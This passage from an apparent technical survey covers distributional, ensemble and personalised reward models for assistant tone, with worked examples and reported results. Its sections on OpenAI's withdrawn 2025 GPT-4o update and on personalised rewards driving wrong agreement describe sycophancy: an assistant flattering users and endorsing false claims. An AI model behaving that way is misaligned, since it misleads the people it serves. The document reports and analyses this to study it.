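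Researchers could recruit several hundred people and give each a test like the one proposed earlier for warmth, using a hundred pairs of replies that differ only in praise. Some of each person's choices would show whether they like or dislike praise, and the rest would serve as training data.

The researchers would then divide the training data in two ways. In the sorted version, one set would hold the choices of people who like praise and the other the choices of people who dislike it. In the mixed version, the researchers would randomly assign people to two sets of the same sizes as the sorted ones, so each set would include people with both tastes. They would train one assistant on each of the four sets, using the same starting model and the same β, and count how often each assistant praises users in new conversations.

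The two versions contain the same choices, so any difference between them must come from combining people with opposed tastes. With the 55 and 45 percent groups from the earlier example, the two mixed assistants should praise in about 72 percent of replies. The sorted pair should average 55 percent, weighted by group size. If all four assistants praised about equally often, the cause would be tastes that raters share, the reward model or the starting model.

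Further comparisons could separate those causes. If the reward model is flawed, even the assistant trained by people who dislike praise might flatter, contrary to the choices those people made on pairs kept out of training. Starting training from both an effusive model and a plain one would show how much the starting model affects the result. To test for blandness, the same people could read twenty replies in a row from each assistant and say how dull or repetitive they found them.

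Existing data fall short of this. HelpSteer2 has individual ratings, but its replies differ in content as well as tone. Outsiders also can't reconstruct what happened in commercial assistants, because developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds or training since 2022 (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025).

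## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

In an earlier example, 70 percent of raters valued a reply's warmth at +1 and 30 percent at −4, and the pooled votes gave warmth a weight close to zero. A scalar reward model scores the warm reply almost the same as a plain one, and its output doesn't show that 30 percent of raters strongly dislike the warmth. A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply, so developers can see that raters disagree about a reply and decide what to do about it.

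### Two ways to predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues train distributional models on ordinary pooled choices. As in their theory of the Borda count, each rater always picks the reply they value more at the time, so the warm reply gets 70 percent of votes against the plain one. The 51.7 percent calculated earlier was for raters who sometimes pick the reply they value less.

Their mean-and-variance version predicts two numbers for reply A, a mean mA and a standard deviation sA, and assumes that the reply's values follow a normal curve. If the values of A and B vary independently, the difference between them also follows a normal curve, and A wins whenever the difference is above zero:

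P(A over B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The loss for a choice of A is

loss = −log Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

A single choice shows only which reply the rater valued more, so the model has to infer the spread from many comparisons. A contested reply loses to bad replies and beats good ones more often than a less contested reply with the same mean. For example, a reply with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 beats a poor reply that everyone values at −2 in 98 percent of comparisons, and an excellent reply that everyone values at +2 in 2 percent. With a standard deviation of 4, the figures are 69 and 31 percent.

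The categorical version divides the range of values into evenly spaced steps and predicts the probability of each step for each reply, instead of using a normal curve. The probability of any pair of steps, one for A and one for B, is the product of their two probabilities. The chance that A beats B is the sum of these products over the pairs where A's step is higher, plus half the sum over ties. The loss is again the negative log probability of the observed choice.

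The categorical version can represent the warm reply exactly, with a probability of 0.7 at +1 and 0.3 at −4. The normal version can match only the true mean, −0.5, and the true standard deviation, √(0.7 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 3.5²) ≈ 2.3. Its curve then peaks at −0.5, a value that no rater holds, and it predicts that only 41 percent of raters prefer the warm reply to the plain one.

The normal version would not learn a mean of −0.5 from votes alone, because its formula gives the higher mean to whichever reply wins more than half the votes. If the data contained only these two replies, it would learn that warmth is good on average. The categorical version can rank a majority's favourite below its rival, but it can't learn from anonymous votes when to do so, because two groups of users can cast the same votes even when their average scores favour opposite replies.

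Predicting a spread can still reveal where raters disagree. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. All raters value an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value an option at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value is still its number. But option 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8 and option 0.9 has a count of 0.5, so an ordinary reward model ranks 0.7 above 0.9, even though 0.9 has the higher average value. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread for the options above 0.8.

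### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model's score may also be uncertain because the model has trained on too few comparisons. The learned weight on warmth has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 votes between the warm and plain replies, and about 0.02 after 10,000, while the standard deviation of the raters' tastes stays at 2.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their models describe the spread in tastes, which would remain even with unlimited data.

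*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, focuses on uncertainty from limited data. One common method trains several reward models, or several small output layers on top of one language model, and uses the standard deviation of their scores to measure uncertainty. Another estimates how far the model's parameters could vary and still fit the data. In the framework's experiments, the size of the language model and its prior training affected performance most.

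Comparing the scores of several reward models can miss disagreement among raters entirely. Models trained on millions of pooled votes would all learn nearly the same small weight for warmth, and their agreement would not show whether the raters agreed. The models might also give very different scores to a reply in a rare dialect that every rater would have liked. More data would bring the scores for the dialect reply closer together, but someone has to decide whose taste in warmth should count.

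A predicted spread also mixes lasting tastes with passing moods. If the raters in the warmth example choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, two different raters disagree 50 percent of the time, and one rater contradicts their own earlier choice 29 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues use the gap between these rates to separate tastes from moods, but measuring it requires repeated choices from the same rater, which a model trained on single anonymous choices doesn't have.

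### Detecting disagreement in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a predicted spread responds to a known conflict. They trained distributional models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, on its harmlessness labels and on both together, without saying which objective lay behind a label. They summarised each model with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

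where the first variance is taken across replies. A value of 1 would mean that the reply's text fully determines its value, and lower values leave more to hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions attributed much more of the variation to hidden context when the objectives were mixed. But they gave very different figures for the same helpfulness data, so 1 − r² is not a reliable measure of how much raters disagree. The conflict between helping and refusing is also much stronger than most disagreements about apologies.

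In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues set the harder task of identifying individual pairs that real raters disagreed on. They revised the mean-and-variance model to use the strength of preferences as well as their direction. A difference in value of less than 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant one. Training matches the predicted probability of each label to the share of raters who gave it. They also trained a categorical model directly on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores.

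In the table, accuracy is the share of raters' choices that a model predicts correctly. Detection is the chance that the model rates a pair with significant preferences on both sides as more divisive than a pair without them, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
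| Original mean-and-variance | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Revised mean-and-variance | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Categorical, trained on scores | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The original version predicted choices in MultiPref barely better than chance. The revised version matched the scalar model's accuracy and detected some disagreement among raters, but even the best detection result is modest. A developer who used it to find contested replies would miss many and flag many that raters agreed on.

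### What anchors add

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that votes don't fully determine the numbers in a mean-and-variance model. The predicted votes stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, as with scalar scores, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. A standard deviation of 2.3 therefore means little by itself. Since raters only compare replies to the same message, the scale could even differ between a message about grief and one about a spreadsheet. The cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for ties and slight preferences fix the scale but not the zero point.

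Fang and colleagues remove both ambiguities with anchors, which are labels that state whether a single reply passes a low quality threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, with thresholds of 0 and 2, a reply that passes the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

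The solution depends on the values following a normal curve, and the values for the warm reply are far from normal. If the thresholds were −2 and 0, 70 percent of raters would pass the reply at both, because nobody's value lies between the two. The formula would then divide by zero.

Existing datasets rarely have these labels, so Fang and colleagues produced them with another reward model or with DeepSeek models as judges. When they trained small Llama models on MultiPref, the scalar model reached 71.7 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The mean-and-variance model reached 73.2 percent without anchors, and the versions with anchors reached 78 to 82 percent. With half the anchor labels, the models still outperformed nearly all the alternatives. Anchors also weakened a strong correlation between a reply's predicted mean and its predicted spread.

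The scalar models did not have the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from the information about quality in the judges' labels rather than from modeling disagreement better. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with labels from DeepSeek's Flash model scored 58.2 percent, slightly below the scalar model's 59.3 percent. The judges' labels also don't record how people disagreed. They set the scale of the spread by a machine's standard of quality, which may not match how strongly people like or dislike a tone.

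### Many-peaked predictions and repeated ratings

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts a spread of scores without assuming its shape. A language model reads the conversation and the reply, and a small diffusion network, the kind many image generators use, turns random noise into a score step by step. Each run gives a different score, and 32 runs form the predicted distribution. The researchers trained the main version on 569,000 replies rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They trained a second version only on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, for which they had to invent target scores with a fixed gap of 1 between the two.

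The researchers compared the main version's predictions with HelpSteer2's individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters' helpfulness scores differed by at least two points on 43 percent of replies, and 24 percent received both low and high scores.

For helpfulness, the diffusion model's predictions were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every reply. The model's predicted ratings would have to shift by an average of 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the shifts were 0.85 and 1.02 points, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of distance.

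The model also predicted several peaks more often when raters were further apart:

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high scores | 63.2% |

Correctness showed almost the same pattern. The trend is clear, but individual predictions are unreliable. The model missed more than a third of the replies that received both low and high scores. Its figures also imply that nearly half of its predictions with multiple peaks were for replies whose raters were within a point of each other. The human ratings are also a rough standard, because so few people scored each reply that one careless score can look like a second peak.

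Models that predict disagreement may also predict too little difference between contested replies and the rest. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that predicted variances generally rose with the real ones but clustered around the middle of the range. The models understated the variance of the most divisive items and rarely predicted zero for items on which people agreed. Some models that learned the whole distribution of ratings ranked items better than models that learned only the variance.

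On five general benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for a scalar model trained on the same data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of similar size trained on different data, scored 76.9 percent. Predicting a spread of scores seems to help somewhat, but other differences between reward models can matter much more.

### Choosing a tone from a spread

A developer still has to turn each spread into something that training can maximise. To see how much the choice of rule matters, add a curt reply whose values are the opposite of the warm reply's:

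| Reply | Value to 70% of raters | Value to 30% of raters | Average | Prefer it to the plain reply | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | +1 | −4 | −0.5 | 70% | −4 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Curt | −1 | +4 | +0.5 | 30% | −1 |

Maximising the average score selects the curt reply. A majority vote selects the warm reply, which wins 70 percent of the vote against each of the others. Maximising the 10th percentile selects the plain reply.

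A quantile rule can select any of the three replies, depending on the quantile. The plain reply ranks first below the 30th percentile, the warm one between the 30th and 70th, and the curt one above the 70th. If the developer replaced the true distributions with normal curves with the same means and standard deviations, the rule would never select the warm reply. Its curve would be as wide as the curt reply's but centred one unit lower, so it would rank below the curt reply at every quantile.

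Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several cautious rules from one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the possible scores r of one reply. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who shifts probability towards the low scores but incurs a penalty, set by β, for departing from the predicted distribution. When β is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, so the cautious score is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the cautious score approaches the worst possible score. If the scores follow a normal curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Developers already used this variance penalty as a rule of thumb.

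The next table applies the formula to the warm and curt replies. The plain reply always scores 0.

| β | Warm, exact | Warm, normal formula | Curt, exact | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.78 | −0.76 | +0.26 | Curt |
| 1 | −2.81 | −3.13 | −0.65 | Plain |
| 0.1 | −3.88 | −26.75 | −0.96 | Plain |

At β = 0.1, the normal formula scores the warm reply far below −4, the lowest score any rater gives it. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect reply a high score and two a low one. When β is small, the normal formula gives that reply a score below all ten.

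For simplicity, they set this β equal to the one that limits how far the assistant drifts from its starting model, though they note the two could differ. At the common value of 0.1, the rule comes close to giving every rater a veto. If 99 percent of raters valued warmth at +1 and 1 percent at −4, the warm reply would score −3.54 and lose to the plain one. That much caution may be sensible when a low score could mean the reward model is making a mistake, the problem Hahami and colleagues want to solve, but it is much harder to defend when the score comes from a person with unusual taste.

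Experiments suggest that some caution improves quality in general. Fang and colleagues used different quantiles of the predicted scores to choose the best of several replies, and found that lower quantiles selected better replies, as judged by a stronger reward model. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each reply's mean score, which raised their model's accuracy at picking the best reply by between 0.06 and 0.38 points. The same penalty would switch the choice in the warmth example from the curt reply to the plain one.

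None of these experiments measured how caution affects tone, so the effect has to be inferred. Caution about low scores favours replies that nobody dislikes, which could make assistants blander. Imagine five optional tone features, such as a joke or a compliment. For each feature, 90 percent of raters value it at +1 and a random 10 percent at −4. A reply with all five is worth 2.5 more than a plain one on average, but the 5th percentile is negative for any combination of features, so a developer who maximised the 5th percentile would remove them all. The same rule could make an assistant less ingratiating if a small group hated flattery, but it would not discourage mild agreement that bothered nobody.

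### The same person judges both replies

The main objection to giving each reply a separate spread is that the same person compares both replies. If that person dislikes warmth, two warm replies will both lose value.

Suppose two replies are equally warm, but the second explains the formula slightly better and every rater values it 0.2 more, so they all prefer it. The mean-and-variance formula, using the true standard deviation of 2.3 for each reply, predicts that the second reply wins only Φ(0.2 / √(5.25 + 5.25)) ≈ 52 percent of the time. It treats the replies as if two different randomly chosen people had valued them, so the disagreement about warmth outweighs the difference in quality.

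The categorical version makes the same assumption. It predicts 79 percent if its steps are fine enough to separate the two replies, and 50 percent if they are not. Noise in people's choices reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the second reply were better by 2 and raters chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, it would win 88 percent of the time, but a normal model with independent spreads would predict about 70 percent.

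Near-unanimous votes between similar replies would train the model to shrink the replies' spreads or exaggerate the gap between their means. The model could then understate how much raters disagree about warmth. This may be one reason the original mean-and-variance model predicted choices so badly, although nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and add a correlation ρ to the variance of the difference, which becomes

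sA² + sB² − 2ρ × sA × sB

If the two scores have a correlation ρ of 1 and equal spreads, their difference has zero variance and the model correctly predicts a unanimous vote. But in the revised model, ρ is set from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. In the example, raters who noticed the better explanation would not call it a tie, so ρ would be zero and the correction would have no effect. The revised model's better results also can't be credited to the correlation, because its loss and its use of ties and preference strengths changed at the same time.

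The objection still applies to Fang and colleagues' model, which adds the two variances without a correlation term, and to Wang and colleagues' model, which draws each reply's scores separately.

### Small ensembles that match the vote

Another design replaces the spread around each reply with several complete reward models, each of which scores both replies. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing and weighting these models so that the total weight of those that score reply A higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the warmth example, a model with a weight of 0.7 would give warmer replies higher scores, and another with a weight of 0.3 would give them lower scores. Both would give the better explained of two warm replies a higher score, so the ensemble would correctly predict a unanimous vote.

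A small ensemble can work for the same reason a small opinion poll can. If k raters drawn at random each contributed a model of their own taste, the expected squared error in the predicted share would be at most 1/(4k), or about 0.03 for eight models. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error.

The training method needs several raters' votes on each pair, but not a record of who cast them. It trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains a second on the first one's errors, and keeps adding models this way, adjusting the weights after each addition. If 70 percent of raters prefer the warm reply, a first model that favours it predicts 100 percent support. The error of −30 points pushes the second model towards the plain reply, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two models then match the vote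 exactly.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, a dataset labelled by other reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single deterministic reward model could, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

That comparison treats a single reward model as predicting unanimous support for whichever reply it scores higher. But a Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70 percent vote, so the ensemble's more important advantage is that each member represents a coherent taste that a developer could use to train a separate assistant. The members ranked new replies quite differently. For MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. However, low correlations could reflect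 errors in weak models as well as different human tastes.

Reward models with a hidden user variable also score both replies from one point of view. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a design that infers this variable from a user's choices and feeds it to the reward model. However, Kim and Kim found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that such a model can learn to ignore the variable when data are sparse, and then it scores replies the same way for every user.

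### What a choice among three replies reveals

Pairwise votes often cannot show which tastes go together. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this for the case where the values raters assign to replies are normally distributed and may be correlated. Infinitely many patterns of correlation would produce the same pairwise votes, but asking people to choose the best of three replies is enough to identify the pattern.

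In a simple example, raters compare two warm replies and a plain one. Half the raters prefer warmth, half prefer the plain reply, and each half is evenly split on which warm reply is better worded. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50 to 50, which would also happen if each rater's values for the three replies were unrelated. When raters choose the best of all three, the plain reply gets 50 percent of the votes and each warm reply gets 25 percent, whereas with unrelated values each reply would get a third.

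Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether a model could predict a person's choice between two items after seeing how that person ranked four others. In one simulation, every item was equally popular, so only correlations between items could help predict a choice. A model trained on choices among three items was 79 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for one trained on pairs. The improvement was smaller on real data about films, jokes and sushi. On one sushi dataset, accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent, but a simple model without correlations reached 66 percent.

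The correlations also matter when a system can offer more than one option. For a two-item sushi menu, the simple model chose two cuts of tuna, which the same people tend to like. The model trained on three-way choices paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides people but appeals to many who like tuna less. An assistant that offered two drafts could similarly make one warm and one plain.

The assistant can't learn from a spread or an ensemble which users want which tone. Halpern and colleagues aim only to reproduce the vote shares, not the true distribution of raters' tastes. Even if the ensemble correctly estimated that 30 percent of people want a plain reply, the assistant would still need to learn that Carla is one of them.

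## Making the reward or the reply depend on the user

ChatGPT's history since 2025 shows how hard it is to find one tone for users who want different ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it the following week because it flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

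OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. This account suggests that training relied too heavily on momentary approval, not that users' opposing tastes cancelled out.

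GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and this time users complained that the assistant was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and soon made GPT-5 friendlier by adding phrases such as "Good question". Other users then complained that they had preferred the plainer manner.

That November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a warmer default and a choice of eight styles, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI also began testing separate settings for warmth, concision and emojis. Komando (2026) writes in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that ChatGPT has had five settings for how it talks since December 2025, but that most people have never opened them.

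OpenAI has also kept adjusting the default. In June 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant more conversational (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*). In December, after complaints that ChatGPT no longer called people by name, OpenAI admitted that it had overcorrected when it told an earlier model to use names less. Keverenge (2026) covers the fix in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*.

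These complaints show that both groups exist, but not how large they are. People who are happy with a tone rarely write about it, and the same person could have disliked both the flattery in April and the coldness in August.

### Ways to represent a user

A personalised reward model computes r(reply, user) instead of r(reply), so reply A's tone can score +2 for Ana and −1 for Carla. The main designs differ in how they represent the user.

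One design records who made each choice and learns a profile for that person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that trains the assistant directly with DPO. Each user's profile is a set of weights on shared vectors, and the weighted combination goes before the user's message, where the model processes it like ten extra words that the user doesn't see. Part of the training loss uses this profile and part uses a generic one, which the assistant also uses for people without a profile.

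A second design combines several complete reward models, like the small ensembles described earlier, but lets their weights depend on the user or the context:

P(A over B) = sum over models k of mₖ × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

Here mₖ is the weight on model k, and the weights add up to 1. *MiCRo* (2025) first learns the component models, then uses 50 labelled examples per attribute to train a router that sets their weights from the context. One of its tests uses the dataset from Pitis and colleagues, which includes a written criterion with every pair, so the router learns to follow a stated preference and doesn't have to discover a hidden one.

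A third design scores replies on a few shared dimensions and gives each user personal weights:

r(reply, user) = shared score + w₁(user) × f₁(reply) + w₂(user) × f₂(reply) + …

If f₁ measures warmth and f₂ measures apology, the system has to learn only two numbers about Carla. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built such dimensions by having a language model rewrite Reddit comments so that only one attribute changed, such as formality, humour or empathy. They trained small models to recognise 19 attributes, then learned how much each of 45 Reddit communities attended to each one. Support communities emphasised empathy, while conflict-oriented ones valued sarcasm and directness. The attention weights can't be negative, so by themselves they measure how much an attribute matters, but not whether people want more or less of it. The weights also describe whole communities, whose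 members may disagree.

The simplest option is to put a written description of the user's preferences in the prompt. This needs no training, and users can read the description and correct it.

### How many choices identify a camp

Suppose that half of all users value warmth at +2 and half at −2. Users in the first camp pick a warm reply over a plain one 88 percent of the time, and users in the second do so 12 percent of the time. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the matching camp by 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.4, which adds 2 to the log-odds:

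log-odds that the user likes warmth = 2 × (warm choices − plain choices)

If a user chooses the warm reply once, there is an 88 percent chance that they prefer a warm tone. When warm replies lead by two choices, the chance is 98 percent. It takes 2.5 comparisons on average for either tone to gain a two-choice lead. If the system always asks for three comparisons and goes with the majority, it identifies the preferred tone for 96 percent of users. A single default tone would give half of users the tone they dislike.

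Weaker tastes take much longer to identify:

| Strength of each camp's taste | How often users pick the tone they prefer | Choices needed to place 95% of users correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 |

The number of choices needed to identify a user's taste grows roughly with the inverse square of the taste's strength. Weak tastes are therefore the hardest to identify, but mistakes about them also do less harm.

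In ordinary use, few pairs of replies differ mainly in warmth. If one pair in ten did, as with emotional content in Community Alignment, a user would have to make about 30 comparisons to provide three informative choices. The number needed also depends on the sizes of the camps. If 90 percent of users liked warmth, a user who picked one plain reply would still be slightly more likely to belong to the warm camp (55 percent), and it would take a second plain choice to make the other camp more likely.

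A system can also settle on a tone too early. At β = 0.1, a personal weight of +2 makes nearly every reply warm, so a user wrongly assigned that weight would hardly ever see the tone they prefer. The system has to keep offering both tones for a while or give the user an easy way to override its choice.

### Warm and impersonal adapters

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train separate warm and impersonal versions of an assistant and choose between them for each request. They also train concise and thorough versions. Each version is an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed language model.

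To train the warm adapter, the researchers have it answer a request, then have a larger model write a critique explaining what would make the answer warmer without losing useful content. The original language model is given this critique and, at each word of the adapter's answer, computes probabilities for the next word. The adapter is trained to match those probabilities. The researchers leave out answers for which the critique identifies nothing to improve. Answers from adapters trained with this rule won 61 percent of comparisons with answers from adapters trained without it.

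A router picks one adapter or mixes two, depending on the request. The mixing formula can also subtract the opposite style. If a user asks for a warm and concise answer, and the strength is 1 on both dimensions, the formula gives the warm and concise adapters weights of 0.75 each and the impersonal and thorough adapters weights of −0.25 each.

The researchers tested the system on 499 requests from PRISM. A language model judged which answer better fitted the preference, and ties counted as half a win.

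| Alternative | Wins for the full method |
|---|---|
| Same router, but a written style description instead of an adapter | 61.7% |
| Adapters trained from style descriptions without critiques | 59.6% |
| Adapters trained to copy the teacher's complete answers | 54.4% |

The full method also beat using any single adapter for every request. Mixing helped most for warm and concise answers, which won 89 percent of comparisons with the warm adapter alone and 72 percent with the concise one. For warm and thorough answers, the mixture did slightly worse than the thorough adapter alone, winning 47 percent of comparisons.

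The results give little evidence that the system can discover a preference the user hasn't stated, because the researchers rewrote the requests to express the preference. One request, for five benefits of working from home, includes "Keep it friendly and short, please!" Carla could get plain answers from this system by asking for them, but the experiment doesn't show that the system would recognise her taste from a neutral question about a formula.

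A second experiment came closer to that. A tutor had to work out from a simulated student's reactions whether the student wanted direct explanations or guiding questions. When that preference changed partway through, 76.7 percent of student replies contained no complaint, compared with 79.2 percent for a tutor that knew about the change in advance.

### Learning a taste during 24 questions

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a system that starts without any preference data. Simulated students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For every question, the system picks two of six tutoring styles, such as a rigorous prover or a patient coach, and the student chooses between the resulting answers.

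The measure of failure is regret:

regret = 2 × value of the best answer − value of the first answer shown − value of the second

The system must show two different answers, so some regret is unavoidable. The researchers subtract that regret, then report how much of the rest a method removes compared with showing random pairs.

The CODuel method describes each student with seven numbers. Six correspond to the styles, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow a language model's prediction of which style suits the question. The method learns how these numbers vary among earlier students, uses that variation to form its first estimate for a new student, and updates the estimate after each choice. If earlier students don't help to predict later ones, it learns about each student from scratch.

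The three test groups each had 350 student arrivals. The first group used eight written profiles, the second combined traits such as preferred tone and answer length, and the third added quirks such as a dislike of numbered lists.

| Method | Written profiles | Combined traits | Added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Everyone's choices pooled | 17% | 32% | 34% |
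| Each student's choices alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

CODuel beat the pooled method by 12 to 31 points, although the pooled method also ignored the question and so had less information. Comparing CODuel with the third row shows that learning from other people cut the remaining regret by about a quarter. Knowing how widely students varied around the average was important, but dividing them into types was unnecessary, since a single bell curve worked as well as a mixture.

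A language model played the students, and the researchers derived the value of each answer from that model's choices. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons. The model agreed with one of them 74 percent of the time and with the other 73 percent, and the two agreed with each other 70 percent of the time. But they were also guessing what a described student would want, so the check does not show that real students would choose the same way.

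### Small gains with real people

Kirk and colleagues ran the best test with real users. They invited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated replies for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The models all used the same small Llama model, except for some of the prompted versions.

| Model | Preferred first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model (out of 100) | Extra amount people would pay per week |
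|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came simply from training on people's choices. Personal profiles added 1.46 points, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Written descriptions made results worse, largely because they led to shorter replies. Similarly, Movva and colleagues got only a small gain from adjusting one personal slope, and HUMAINE did not predict votes much better by using raters' past reasoning.

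The gain may be small for several reasons. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, on replies limited to 50 words, which leave little room for differences in tone. The pooled model could already adapt to the wording of each message. Or most people's tastes may be too weak for personalisation to matter much. The averages also don't show whether a few people with strong tastes gained a lot.

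Sparse data are a general problem. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that only 115 of the 13,383 users in an LM Arena dataset had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked 20 models separately for each of these 115 people and concluded that individual preferences differ dramatically from the global ranking. The average correlation between individual and global rankings was 0.04 with one ranking method and 0.43 with another, using the same votes. Such a large gap suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise. With about 59 queries per person spread over 20 models, even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings.

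Well-chosen questions can partly make up for sparse data, as the calculation with two camps shows. Learning from other users can too. Simulated users are a less reliable substitute. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. After reading a person's conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. People's own ratings matched their top choice 69 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the results for adapters and tutoring styles need confirmation from human users.

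### Privacy and control

Learning someone's taste means keeping information about them. Participants in PRISM-X minded this less when they supplied the information deliberately. On average, they scored the acceptability of active methods, such as stating a preference or rating replies, at 74 out of 100. Passive methods, such as inferring preferences from demographics or chat history, averaged 53. Participants were least comfortable with the use of psychological traits and physical responses.

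Personalising tone takes much less information than many other kinds of personalisation. A warmth setting stores one number, which the user can see and change. Stated preferences also seem fairly stable, since 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted from an AI.

People have to find a setting before they can use it. When a user asks for a particular style, ChatGPT can offer to update the setting, so the user still decides but doesn't have to search through menus.

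### Flattery for people who like it

Personalisation can also remove a safeguard that pooling happened to provide. Suppose everyone values a false statement at −1.5, but half of users value being agreed with at +2 and the other half at −2. Compared with a correction, a reply that wrongly agrees is worth +0.5 to the first group and −3.5 to the second. The agreeing reply gets 33 percent of the pooled vote, and training on that vote at β = 0.1 almost eliminates it. With a personal reward, an assistant that initially agreed half the time would, after training, wrongly agree with the first group in 99 percent of its replies.

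Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when they gave bad advice. Talking to these models also made participants more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise.

In PRISM-X, training on people's choices made the assistant more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the training was pooled or personalised. Avoiding personalisation therefore does not solve the problem. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after controlling for length and other traits.

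A safer design personalises only a chosen list of features and leaves agreement with false claims off the list. Giving accuracy a larger weight in the same sum is weaker protection, because a user's preference for agreement, if strong enough, can still outweigh it.

### Does warmth make assistants less accurate?

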